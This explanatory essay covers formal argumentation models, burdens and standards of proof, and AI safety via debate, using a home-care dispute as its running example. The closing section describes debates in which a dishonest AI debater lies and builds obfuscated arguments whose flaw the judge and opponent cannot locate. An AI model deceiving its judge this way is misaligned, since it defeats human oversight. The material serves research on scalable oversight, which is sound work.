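Andrews and colleagues' main example is a suspect, Miss Scarlett, who denies being at the scene of a crime. Two witnesses say they saw her leave by different exits at the same moment. Two other witnesses can each discredit one of the first two, but their accounts conflict with each other. She can answer either accusation, but no consistent set of arguments answers both, so she loses under preferred semantics. Andrews and colleagues think a challenger should have to commit to one consistent line of attack, and that a claim is "tenable" if its defender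 can answer each such line.

This would protect an argument from a critic, perhaps a language model, that produces a long list of incompatible objections. It could also disadvantage the woman, who doesn't know what went wrong and might reasonably say that either the assessor misheard her or the score belongs to someone else. Tenability also takes more computation. Deciding it on a finite graph is PSPACE-complete, and nobody has found a generally fast method for such problems. Computing the grounded extension takes only the simple loop that produced {C, D}.

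### ASPIC+: arguments with an inside

Dung's graph shows that D attacks A, but not which part of A it attacks. ASPIC+, a framework for specifying argumentation systems, adds this information. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) sets out a revised version of the framework.

An argument in ASPIC+ is a tree that starts from premises and applies rules. Some premises are axioms, which nobody can attack, and the rest are ordinary premises, which anybody can. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion if its conditions hold, while a defeasible rule only supports it. The home-care arguments might use four defeasible rules:

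- If an assessment scores someone "independent", she is independent.
- If she is independent, she should get 12 hours.
- If a nurse reports that someone needs help with every transfer, she needs it.
- If she needs that help, she should get 20 hours.

Under a strict rule, if she should get 12 hours, she shouldn't get 20, and vice versa. A applies the first two defeasible rules in turn, and B applies the other two, so the strict rule makes them rebut each other. D undercuts the rule that leads from the score to her independence, which defeats A because A uses that rule. C undercuts the rule that leads from the nurse's report to her need for help. Anyone building A here has to write down its first step, which was easy to overlook in Toulmin's layout.

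Defeasible rules can also express Walton's argumentation schemes. For example, the expert-opinion scheme becomes a rule, and a bad answer to its critical question about backup evidence becomes an undercutting attack on that rule.

ASPIC+ lets people rank arguments. Rebutting attacks and most undermining attacks normally fail if the attacking argument is weaker than its target. Modgil and Prakken discuss two ways of deriving the ranking. The last-link principle compares only the last defeasible rules in each argument, while the weakest-link principle compares the weakest rules and premises anywhere in each argument. If the care service ranks its guideline highly but trusts phone scores least, A may beat B under the last-link principle but lose under the weakest-link principle.

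Undercutting attacks succeed whatever the ranking. Modgil and Prakken argue that an undercutter already amounts to a preference for not drawing the inference, so a ranking that overrode it would contradict that preference. This seems a sensible protection for the woman. Even if the service decides that its guideline outranks her nurse's opinion, it still has to attack D itself, by disputing either the call's length or the rule that makes short calls unreliable.

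### What the consistency guarantees cover

Suppose the service has 32 hours to divide between the woman and a neighbour. One defeasible argument supports giving the woman 20 hours, a second supports giving the neighbour 20, and a third concludes that the total can't exceed 32. Any two of these conclusions are compatible, but all three together are not. If the only strict rule is that two awards of 20 would break the limit, then only the argument about the limit is attacked. If that argument is ranked above the others, the attack fails. A program could then accept all three arguments and award 40 hours when only 32 are available.

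ASPIC+ avoids this by also requiring the reversed rules (or a similar condition on what strict arguments can prove). Under the reversed rules, if the limit holds and the woman gets 20 hours, the neighbour doesn't, and vice versa. With these rules, and with the limit still ranked highest, preferred semantics gives two extensions. Each respects the limit and awards 20 hours to one client, and choosing between them means settling the parties' original dispute over values.

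Modgil and Prakken prove four results, on the conditions that the axioms are consistent, that the strict rules have this kind of closure, and that the ranking meets some modest requirements:

- If an extension contains an argument, it contains all the smaller arguments inside it.
- It also contains everything that follows from its conclusions by strict rules.
- Its conclusions don't contradict each other directly.
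- They don't contradict each other after someone has drawn all the strict consequences.

These four conditions apply within each grounded or preferred extension but not across extensions, so two preferred extensions can still contradict each other. They also don't require the rules themselves to be reasonable, so a care service that gave 12 hours of care to everyone born under Leo could satisfy all four.

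The choice between strict and defeasible rules can settle a dispute before anyone argues it. If a programmer enters the care guideline as a strict rule, the woman cannot argue that her falls justify an exception, because nobody can attack a strict step.

The reversed rule would also have the odd side effect of implying that anyone who shouldn't get 12 hours isn't independent. Her argument for 20 hours would then become an argument about her physical condition, which is an unusual thing to infer from how much care someone deserves.

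### Scoring arguments by degree

In Dung's framework, D removes A completely, even though a short phone call presumably still has some value. Graded methods give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. A common one is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Rago, Toni and colleagues designed it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* to support decisions about "wicked" problems, which are hard even to formulate clearly.

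Each argument starts with a base score, its strength before anyone considers the other arguments. The method first combines the strengths of everything that attacks it. For attackers with strengths *x₁* to *xₖ*, the formula in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) is:

*attack = 1 − (1 − x₁) × … × (1 − xₖ)*

The combined support uses the same formula, and either total is 0 if there is nothing to combine. The final strength then depends on which total is larger:

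- If attack is at least as large as support: *strength = base × (1 − (attack − support))*
- If support is larger: *strength = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)*

Strengths can be calculated in one pass through a graph without cycles, whereas on some graphs with cycles they never settle (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025, *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*). A and B form a cycle because they attack each other. Replacing those attacks with a separate claim, "cut the hours", which A supports and B attacks, removes the cycle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim starts at 0.5, A at 0.8, B at 0.6, and C and D at 0.5 each.

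| Argument | Calculation | Final strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, under attack from D | 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.4 |
| B, under attack from C | 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.3 |
| Cut the hours | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) | 0.55 |

The claim ends slightly above where it started, so the arguments favour the cut on balance. Suppose the woman shows that the assessor also skipped half the questions, and D rises to 0.8. A then falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, below B's 0.3. The claim drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.14) = 0.43, so the arguments are now against the cut on balance.

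Dung's framework supported neither side, while DF-QuAD gave a strength score of 0.55. The results differ partly because Dung's framework determines which arguments can be accepted, and DF-QuAD measures how strong a claim is. The difference still matters in practice, because a care manager who has to decide would probably read 0.55 as a reason to cut.

It arises because an attack in DF-QuAD is only as strong as the attacker. C and D each halve their targets' strength, so A's lead over B shrinks only from 0.2 to 0.1. If C and D are equally strong, the claim ends above 0.5 for any strength below 1. At 0.99 it ends at 0.501, and the decision depends on the little strength left in two arguments that almost everyone no longer accepts. At exactly 1, A and B both fall to 0 and the claim stays at 0.5, which matches the grounded result.

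Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, prove a related result for a version of the algorithm in which every argument has a base score of 0.5. An argument's strength can reach the minimum of 0 only if the combined attack is at its maximum of 1 and the combined support is 0.

Neither method is clearly right about D. If phone scores are weak evidence, it makes sense to leave A with some strength. If the guideline forbids using them at all, A's strength should drop to 0, which requires giving D a score of 1. The numbers can represent either view, but whoever enters them has to know which is correct.

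Graded methods also disagree with each other. The quadratic energy model, which *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) sets out next to DF-QuAD, adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' to get a total *E*. It then uses:

*strength = base + (1 − base) × h(E) − base × h(−E)*

Here *h(x)* is *x² ÷ (1 + x²)* for positive *x* and 0 otherwise. With the original scores, the claim's final score is about 0.51. When D rises to 0.8, A falls only to 0.488, which is still above B's 0.48, so the claim stays slightly above 0.5. The new evidence about the assessor reverses the balance under DF-QuAD but not under quadratic energy.

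*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) also finds that sensitivity to base scores differs substantially between methods. An attacker at full strength reduces its target's strength to 0 under DF-QuAD, but only halves it under quadratic energy. If D is a conclusive objection to A, DF-QuAD seems the better choice, because quadratic energy would leave A with half its strength.

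### Which numbers would reverse the result?

A person who disputes a score of 0.55 would want to know what could change it. Yin and colleagues study this by giving every arrow a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies the strength passing along it. They interpret a base score as prior belief in an argument and a weight as the argument's relevance to the discussion. Their "contestability problem" is to find weights that give a chosen argument a desired strength. They treat changing the base scores as a separate question, called the counterfactual problem.

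Ordinary DF-QuAD sets every weight to 1. The table shows how far each number, changed on its own, would have to move to lower "cut the hours" from 0.55 to 0.5. Any further change in the same direction would turn the result against the cut.

| Number to change | From | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base score of D | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Base score of C | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Base score of A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Base score of B | 0.6 | 0.8 |
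| Weight of A's support for the claim | 1 | 0.75 |
| Weight of C's attack on B | 1 | 0.67 |

The woman can learn from this that strengthening D modestly would be enough, and she might look for more evidence about the phone call. She could also lower the weight of A's support by arguing that the score is a weak indicator of how many hours someone needs. She cannot raise the weights on D and B because both are already at the maximum.

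Yin and colleagues also show how to find the range of strengths that new weights can produce. For this claim, the range runs from 0.2, when only B counts, to 0.9, when only A does. Under methods such as DF-QuAD, new weights can produce every value in between. If she wanted the claim's strength below 0.2, she would have to change a base score or add an argument.

For larger graphs, they measure how much the result changes when each weight changes slightly. Their algorithm moves all the weights a little in the helpful direction, recalculates, and repeats. They tested it on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with a target halfway between the lowest and highest attainable strengths. It came within 0.01 of the target every time, in under 1.5 seconds on average. The direction of a weight's effect is predictable when the weight reaches the claim by a single path, but may not be when there are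 several paths, some helpful and some harmful.

These results show that the search works, but not that the new weights are justified. In the paper's example, a film recommender rates a film at 0.827 for a user who would rate it at 0.3. Adjusting the weights to suit the user is reasonable there, because users are the authority on their own taste. In the home-care case, the service could use the same algorithm to find weights that support a cut it had already decided to make. Leofante and colleagues require a challenger to offer grounds, and being able to reach a score by changing the weights isn't a ground for that score.

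### Where the arrows and numbers come from

DF-QuAD always returns the same strengths for a given graph and set of base scores, and Dung's definitions are equally exact. If both sides in a dispute have the graph, they shouldn't need to argue about the arithmetic, and whoever rejects the result has to identify a premise, an arrow or a number that is wrong. If the woman's letter contains only A, she has nothing as specific to challenge.

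But the calculation takes the arrows as given. Suppose someone adds the argument that the assessor was new to the district, and draws an arrow from it to A. In Dung's framework, A is then defeated, just as it was by the phone call, unless somebody attacks the new argument. ASPIC+ also requires a rule for why a new assessor makes the score unreliable. A reader can inspect that rule, but ASPIC+ doesn't check whether it is any good. None of these models can detect a missing argument either, so if the file doesn't mention the surgery, C never enters the graph.

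Graded methods can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the woman and her daughter each say that the call lasted ten minutes, and someone enters this as two arguments, each scored 0.5. The combined attack on A rises to 0.75, A falls to 0.2, and the claim drops from 0.55 to 0.45. This reverses the balance, even though the daughter may only be repeating what her mother told her.

Pollock questioned the general idea that reasons add up, pointing out that separate testimonies can strengthen each other, but not if the witnesses have agreed on their story. A language model can phrase one objection in ten ways, so anyone using DF-QuAD has to merge the duplicates first, or each will count as a separate objection. Duplicates make no difference under grounded or preferred semantics, because one unanswered objection is enough to defeat an argument.

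The right source for base scores depends on the kind of dispute. For factual disputes, records of how often phone assessments turn out to be wrong would help. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions* derives scores from people's preferences, which suits a choice that belongs to one person. When two clients want the same eight hours, someone with the authority to decide between them would have to set the scores. Some working systems use a language model to write the arguments and score them. People can then inspect the final step from scores to decision, but may not be able to inspect the model's reasons for choosing 0.8 over 0.6.

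The claim's starting score also affects the result. A start of 0.5 favours neither the cut nor the existing hours. A service that thought people should keep their care unless there was a good case for reducing it might start at 0.2, and the same four arguments would then raise the claim only to 0.28. DF-QuAD allows either number, and the choice between them depends on which side should bear the burden of proof.

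## Burdens and standards of proof

The home-care graph ended with C and D accepted and A and B defeated, so the file justifies neither 12 hours nor 20. The care service still has to provide some number of hours next week, and with the same arguments, that number depends entirely on who bears the burden of proof. The woman keeps her 20 hours if the service must prove that the cut is right, but gets 12 if she must prove that she still needs 20, because neither side has proved its case.

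*A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009) defines the burden of persuasion in terms that fit the graph. A party who bears this burden for a claim needs a justified argument for it once all the evidence is in. Failing to meet the burden doesn't show that the claim is false. A judge can rule against the service because nobody has shown that 12 hours are enough, without believing that the woman needs 20.

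### Production, persuasion and tactics

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for several different duties. Prakken and Sartor separate three of them:

- The *burden of production* is the duty to offer some evidence on an issue. The standard is low, roughly that reasonable people could disagree about the issue after seeing the evidence. A party who offers less than that loses the issue at once.
- The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince whoever decides, to the required standard. It matters only at the end, and it stays with the same party throughout.
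- The *tactical burden* falls on whoever would probably lose if the exchange stopped now. No law assigns it, and it can change hands any number of times.

In a murder trial, the prosecution must produce evidence of a killing and of intent. A defendant who claims self-defence must produce some evidence of it, such as a witness who saw the victim holding a knife. The prosecution must then persuade the court that it was not self-defence, and any reasonable doubt leads to an acquittal. In a contract dispute, a defendant who says she was insane when she accepted the offer usually has to both produce the evidence and persuade the court. If the evidence about her sanity is evenly balanced, the contract stands.

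The home-care case shows the tactical burden most clearly. The table shows how many hours the woman would get under grounded semantics if the exchange stopped at each point. E, the reply to D, is that the assessor visited the next day and confirmed the score.

| Arguments raised | If the service must prove the cut | If the woman must prove her need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 12 |
| A and B | 20 | 12 |
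| A, B and C | 12 | 12 |
| A, B, C and D | 20 | 12 |
| A, B, C, D and E | 12 | 12 |

In Prakken and Sartor's terms, the party with the burden of persuasion has to remove doubt, while the opponent only has to create it. If the service bears this burden, every new argument shifts the tactical burden to the other side, but if the woman bears it, the tactical burden stays with her throughout. Even D, the best objection anyone has raised, does not help her then, because she needs an argument for 20 hours that survives, and C still defeats B. She would need a new report from the nurse.

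They also describe a burden of contesting. In Dutch and Italian civil procedure, a judge must accept a factual claim that the other party doesn't contest, even if nobody has offered evidence for it. If the care service worked this way, she could lose her hours by not answering a letter. The rule may be reasonable between two companies with lawyers, but it is much less so for someone who has just come out of hospital.

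### Who has to answer a critical question?

Walton's critical questions leave open whether the person asking one must support it with evidence, and burdens of proof can settle this. If the woman asks whether the assessor saw her get out of a chair, the service might have to answer, or it might be entitled to wait until she produces evidence that the assessor didn't. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) describes a theory behind each option. On the "shifting burden" theory, asking the question is enough to suspend the argument, while on the "backup evidence" theory the question has no effect until the critic supports it with evidence.

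Carneades, a formal model and computer program, applies whichever theory suits each critical question by turning the question into one of three types of premise. The arguer must support an *ordinary premise* even if nobody questions it. An *assumption* holds until somebody questions it, and then the arguer must support it. An *exception* defeats the argument only if the critic supplies enough support for it.

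Gordon and colleagues sort the questions about expert opinion as follows:

| Critical question | Type of premise | In the home-care case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field | Ordinary premise | The service must show that the assessor is an expert on mobility |
| Opinion | Ordinary premise | The service must show what the assessor reported |
| Expertise | Assumption | The woman need only ask how credible the assessor is |
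| Backup evidence | Assumption | She need only ask whether the assessor saw her stand up |
| Trustworthiness | Exception | She must produce evidence of, say, a target for reducing hours |
| Consistency | Exception | She must produce the nurse's report |

They reason that experts are generally credible and usually base what they say on evidence, so people can assume both until someone questions them. The trustworthiness question is an exception because it is easier to show one case of unreliable behaviour than to prove there has never been any. They also appeal to the principle that the party with better access to the evidence should produce it.

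In the home-care case, that principle seems to count against their classification. If the assessor has a target for reducing hours, the proof is in the service's files, which the woman can't see. Similarly, an AI system's operator has the test results and the record of past errors. Trustworthiness would be better treated as an assumption here, so that the woman only has to question it. Gordon and colleagues allow for this, since they call the type of premise a policy issue that depends on the domain. But the choice is easy to overlook, because her letter would read the same either way. If a developer entered backup evidence as an exception, A would stand until the woman proved that the assessor had no proper basis for the score.

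An assumption is weaker than a legal presumption. A presumption is a rule that allows a court, once a party has proved certain facts, to treat something else as true unless there is evidence against it. The party who wants to rebut a presumption has to produce that evidence, so merely questioning it has no effect. Suppose the care guideline presumed that everyone recovers within twelve weeks of surgery. The woman could not rebut this by asking how anyone knows, and would need something like a letter from her surgeon.

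### Four standards of proof

Once both sides have met their burdens of production, someone has to decide how strong a case must be. Gordon and Walton, in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, give definitions that a program can apply. An argument is *applicable* if its premises hold and none of its exceptions does. An audience, such as a jury or a care manager, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. The standards are then:

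- *Scintilla of evidence*: at least one applicable argument supports the claim.
- *Preponderance of the evidence*: the heaviest applicable argument for the claim outweighs the heaviest one against it.
- *Clear and convincing evidence*: the claim meets the preponderance standard, its heaviest supporting argument weighs more than a threshold α, and the margin over the heaviest opposing argument is more than a threshold β.
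- *Beyond reasonable doubt*: the claim meets the clear and convincing standard, and the heaviest opposing argument weighs less than a threshold γ.

C and D are both entered as established exceptions, so neither A nor B is applicable, and the cut fails even the scintilla standard. Suppose instead that the nurse has visited again since the surgery and stands by her report, and that a home visit has confirmed the score. A and B are then both applicable. The care manager gives A a weight of 0.7 and B 0.5, and α is set at 0.6 and β at 0.3.

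| Standard | Test | Does the cut meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scintilla of evidence | A is applicable | Yes |
| Preponderance | 0.7 is more than 0.5 | Yes |
| Clear and convincing | 0.7 is more than 0.6, but the margin of 0.2 is less than 0.3 | No |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Requires clear and convincing evidence | No |

To reach "clear and convincing", the service would have to raise A above 0.8 or bring B below 0.4. If γ were 0.2, proof beyond reasonable doubt would require B to be below 0.2.

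The standard also determines how much the burden matters. Under preponderance, the cut goes ahead whoever bears the burden, because the woman's case for 20 hours has a weight of 0.5 against 0.7 for the cut. The burden would matter only in a tie or when neither side has an applicable argument, as in the original graph. Under the clear and convincing standard, neither side can prove its case, so whoever bears the burden loses. This happens whenever the two weights are within 0.3 of each other. A care service that accepts the burden of proof may therefore be conceding very little if the standard is preponderance.

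Gordon and colleagues mention O.J. Simpson, whom a criminal court acquitted of murder and who then lost a civil case about the same killing. The two verdicts are compatible because the civil standard is lower. (Their 2007 version of Carneades also had a very strict standard, dialectical validity, which a claim meets only if no opposing argument stands. B would be enough to block the cut under that standard, however little it weighed.)

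Gordon and Walton count only the heaviest argument on each side instead of adding weights together, because arguments are rarely independent. This avoids DF-QuAD's double counting, since repeating an argument doesn't change the maximum weight. However, reports from three nurses who visited separately would count for no more than one, unless the care manager combined them into a single argument and gave it more weight. Combining arguments also takes judgement. In an example Gordon and Walton take from Prakken, heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but some joggers find the combination pleasant.

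The weights are not probabilities, because the weights of a claim and its denial can add up to more than 1, as when "she should get 12 hours" scores 0.7 and its denial scores 0.5. Gordon and Walton reject proposals to define preponderance as a probability such as 0.51, because people usually argue about facts when they lack the statistics to calculate a probability. That is fair for most disputes, but where an error rate is known, the care manager should use it when choosing a weight.

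*Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, by the legal scholars Allen and Stein, rejects the probabilistic reading for a different reason. It argues that the burden of proof requires a court to decide which party's story makes the most sense, considering how coherent it is and how much of the evidence it covers. One story is that the woman has recovered. Another is that she still needs help but told a stranger on the phone that she was managing. Either would explain both the old report and the new score. Comparing whole stories seems closer to how a care manager would think about the file. But if the two stories are equally good, the care manager still needs to know who bears the burden.

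### Putting the burden into the graph

Carneades does not use Dung's extensions to decide which claims are acceptable. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) starts from Dung's approach and adds the burden in a second stage. The first stage uses grounded semantics to label every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. The second stage revises only the undecided ones. If a party has the burden of persuasion for an argument's conclusion, the method rejects that argument unless all its earlier steps are accepted and it is stronger than every argument for the opposite conclusion that has not been rejected. Unresolved doubt therefore counts against the argument that carries the burden and in favour of an argument for the opposite conclusion.

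In one malpractice example, a doctor is liable for harm to a patient unless she was not negligent, and she was not negligent if she followed the medical guidelines. Everyone agrees that the patient was harmed, but the evidence conflicts on whether the doctor followed the guidelines.

1. In the first stage, the two arguments about the guidelines attack each other, so both are undecided. The arguments about negligence and liability depend on them or conflict with arguments that do, so these are undecided too. Only the harm is accepted.
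2. Italian law requires the doctor to prove that she was not negligent. Her argument for this rests on a disputed step, so the method rejects it and accepts the argument that she was negligent.
3. Her defence against liability relied on her not being negligent, so it fails as well. With nothing left to oppose it, the argument for liability is accepted.

The result is the same if the patient has the overall burden of proving liability, because the doctor still has the burden on negligence. Calegari and Sartor call this an inversion of the burden.

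At this point, the method treats the doctor as negligent but does not decide whether she followed the guidelines. An optional step makes the labels consistent and accepts that she did not follow the guidelines. An AI system that keeps records would probably be safer without this step. If the woman fails to prove that she needs help and the system stores "can transfer unaided" as a finding, next year's review would treat a gap in the evidence as a fact about her.

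If only A and B had been raised, and neither had priority, both would be undecided. If the service then bore the burden, A would be rejected and B accepted, and if the woman bore it, the reverse would happen. In the full graph, C and D have already defeated A and B, so the second stage has nothing to revise. The burden still decides the case, but only through the simpler rule that whoever bears it needs a justified argument.

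It is debatable whether failing to prove a claim should establish its opposite. Prakken and Sartor (2011), in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, think this depends on the burden. If the party making the main claim fails to prove it, the claim is merely unproven. But if a burden has been inverted, as in the malpractice case, and the evidence is balanced, the opposite counts as established. They criticize Carneades for treating burdens and standards as separate settings. In a murder trial, Carneades can imply that the accused has met a burden of persuasion on self-defence, although he has no such burden in law.

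The distinction would matter to the woman after the decision. If the service fails to prove that 12 hours are enough, it should be free to arrange a proper visit and try again. If she instead had an inverted burden of proving that she needs help, evenly balanced evidence would establish that she doesn't, and the service could use that conclusion in other arguments.

### Should burdens be uneven when the aim is truth?

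An uneven burden of proof needs some defence because it makes one side lose on evidence that would have let the other side win. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the burden of proof in its place*, argue that legitimate cases are much rarer than people suppose. They define your burden as heavier than your opponent's if rationality requires you to provide better evidence or arguments. They think everyone in a reasoned discussion normally has to give reasons for their claims. When a discussion aims at truth, uneven burdens are justified only in special cases. Law and formal debate are different because they do not aim at truth in the relevant sense.

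One argument for this view is that evidence for a claim is equally evidence against its denial. If a phone score raises the probability that the woman can manage alone from 50 to 60 percent, it lowers the probability that she can't from 50 to 40. Someone who only wants the truth therefore has no reason to demand stronger evidence for one answer than for the other.

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2013), in *Burdens of proof and the case for unevenness*, accept that argument but think it covers only one kind of burden. They distinguish an attitudinal burden, the requirement to *have* enough evidence for your position, from a dialectical burden, the requirement to *provide* it in a discussion.

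They agree that attitudinal burdens are even when truth is the only aim. The burdens become uneven when somebody has to act and one mistake would be worse than the other. In an example adapted from Dare and Kingsbury, a man wants to clean the gutters and doesn't know whether a ladder is safe. He should stay off it unless he has good evidence that it is safe, and nobody has to prove that it is unsafe. By contrast, when a driver who is late for an appointment reaches a fork in the road, a wrong turn is equally bad in either direction, so neither choice needs stronger evidence than the other.

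Dialectical burdens can be uneven even between people who care only about truth, because they have limited time. Making a stranger prove that his name is Chris would waste time, but someone who says that the Crimean War was faked should give some evidence before anyone else spends time investigating the claim.

The philosopher Michael Rescorla doubts that challenging an ordinary claim moves the burden of proof to the challenger. In his view, the challenger only has to explain which premises he might accept, and the speaker still has to defend the claim. Aijaz and colleagues reply that the speaker keeps this duty, but that in ordinary conversation it is much lighter than the challenger's. Rescorla's division of duties seems suitable for contested decisions, whoever is right about ordinary conversation. The woman should say whether she disputes the score, the guideline or the amount of risk,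 and the service should still have to defend the cut.

The distinction between believing and acting is useful for AI systems. Whether the woman can get out of a chair is a question of truth, so a system should estimate the probability without leaning either way. Whether to cut her hours is a decision, and the cost of each mistake can set the standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability that she can manage alone, *H* the harm of cutting hours she needs, and *W* the waste of leaving her with hours she doesn't need. The cut has the lower expected cost if:

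*(1 − p) × H < p × W*, which is the same as *p > H ÷ (H + W)*

If the harm is four times as bad as the waste, *p* has to exceed 80 percent. With the earlier invented figures, an "independent" score from a home visit (90 percent) would justify the cut, but the same score from a phone call (60 percent) would not. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent and the phone call would be enough. A system that lowered its estimate of her mobility to be on the safe side, and then applied the 80 percent threshold, would count the same caution twice. It would also present a judgement about how bad each mistake is as a finding of fact.

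### What could put the burden on an AI's operator?

A burden of persuasion works because the party who bears it loses if they fail to meet it. Software has no care hours or money to lose, so in practice a burden "on the AI" has to fall on its operator, which here is the care service.

One possible reason to put the burden on the service is that it wants to change something. Richard Whately, whom Aijaz and colleagues quote, held that a presumption favours whatever is already in place, and that it "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it". The woman has 20 hours, so the service should have to justify taking eight away. But this rule favours people who already receive care, because a new client with the same needs would have to prove them. The service could also avoid the burden by letting every care package expire after a year, so that everyone had to reapply from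 zero. An earlier, worse algorithm may also have set the current hours.

Aijaz and colleagues give a better reason for presumptions, which also limits them. They argue that there can be a presumption in favor of a view when good evidence already supports it, because reopening settled questions wastes effort. The woman's 20 hours had that support when the nurse wrote her report, but C suggests that they may no longer have it. After major surgery, the existing hours are weaker evidence of what she needs, although she may still have arranged her life around them.

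Another ground for assigning the burden of proof is access to information. Aijaz and colleagues point out that tax authorities ask taxpayers to document their income because taxpayers have the records. In the home-care case, the information is divided between the woman, who knows how she gets out of bed, and the service, which knows how long the call lasted, what the assessor asked and how often phone scores turn out to be wrong. If the service runs the AI system, it can also test the system on altered files, which she can't do. Carneades can represent this division because it assigns burdens premise by premise.

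However, someone's access to information is a stronger reason to make them produce it than to make them lose if the question stays unresolved. It could be reasonable to require the woman to let a nurse visit her without also making her bear the risk that the visit is inconclusive. But if the service has lost its recording of the call, deciding that point against the service would give it a reason to keep its recordings.

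The harm an error could cause is probably the strongest ground, since a wrong cut could leave her with a broken hip. But that depends on where the eight hours go. If they would go to a neighbour who is just as likely to fall, the two mistakes are about equally bad, and the case looks more like the fork in the road than the ladder. If the parties disagree about how to weigh one client's risk against another's, they will disagree about the burden for the same reason that they disagree about the cut.

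Aijaz and colleagues say that the weight of a dialectical burden depends partly on how easy it is to meet. A service with a language model can produce a supporting paragraph or answer an objection in seconds. Each answer may shift the tactical burden back to the woman, who might wait weeks for a letter from her surgeon, so burdens that look equal would require very unequal effort. This is a good reason to require the service to produce records, such as a dated assessment or a recording, and not just more text.

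For a cut like this one, most of these considerations favour putting the burden of persuasion on the service, at least if the hours aren't urgently needed elsewhere. They are less decisive for a new applicant, who has no existing care to protect and knows more about her own needs than the service does.

The formal models take the allocation of burdens as given, so they can't settle who should bear them. Calegari and Sartor start from a list of claims that carry a burden, and Prakken and Sartor's 2011 model takes both the inverted burdens and the standards of proof as inputs. In 2007, Prakken and Sartor had also formalized disputes about who should bear a burden, since courts sometimes depart from the usual allocation for reasons of fairness. But a dispute about the burden can also end undecided, and then it needs a burden of its own. Statutes and court rulings usually end this regress in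 law, and the designer's rules have to end it in a debate between AI systems.

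## How debate between AI systems is meant to work

The standards described so far don't assign anyone to look for objections like D, the one about the phone call, or give anyone a reason to. Debate gives this job to a second AI system and rewards it for succeeding. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

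### The game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each learns to maximize its chance of winning.

The judge could simply be told to choose the debater who said "the most useful true thing". After training, an operator can stop at step 2 and use the answer. A care service could therefore send the woman a recommendation from a system trained by debating other people's files, without any debate about hers.

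Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. If Alice can't answer this, she loses. She can't switch to Hawaii, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska.

A debate follows one path through a tree of possible arguments that may be too large for anyone to read. If both sides argue well, the result is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between two professionals is evidence of which player is stronger.

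Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole false story consistent, while the opponent only has to find one flaw in it. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob argue about a photograph of a cat that the judge can't see. Bob claims it shows a dog, and Alice points to the cat's green eye. Bob says the eye is a blade of grass, and Alice replies that a blade of grass would continue above or below the spot.

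Irving and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether the claim holds in a given setting. Their only formal experiment used handwritten digits. An image classifier that saw six random pixels identified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent when an honest and a lying debater chose the pixels, but only to 74.4 percent if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance.

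### What an opponent adds

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. With one adviser to give it solutions to check, such as a completed sudoku, it can solve those in NP. With two opposing advisers who argue perfectly, it can solve those in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more.

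Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below some 100-bit number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. About 100 splits reduce a range of up to roughly 10³⁰ numbers to a single number, and the judge checks only whether that number is prime.

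The judge may need to read only a small part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find the step and 3 more to check it.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that the judge can settle the last step. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. In the home-care case, if nobody has watched the woman get out of a chair since her surgery, even brilliant debaters could establish that the file is inadequate but not whether she can get up.

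### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, so they cannot always find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that in debates with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can say which step is at fault.

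Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The honest debater uses a quick test to show that the number has factors, without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none below some number X and none above X, so it has none. One of the first two statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, which is believed to be infeasible for a number this size. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the proof that the quick test works must be wrong, but that it's impossible to say which.

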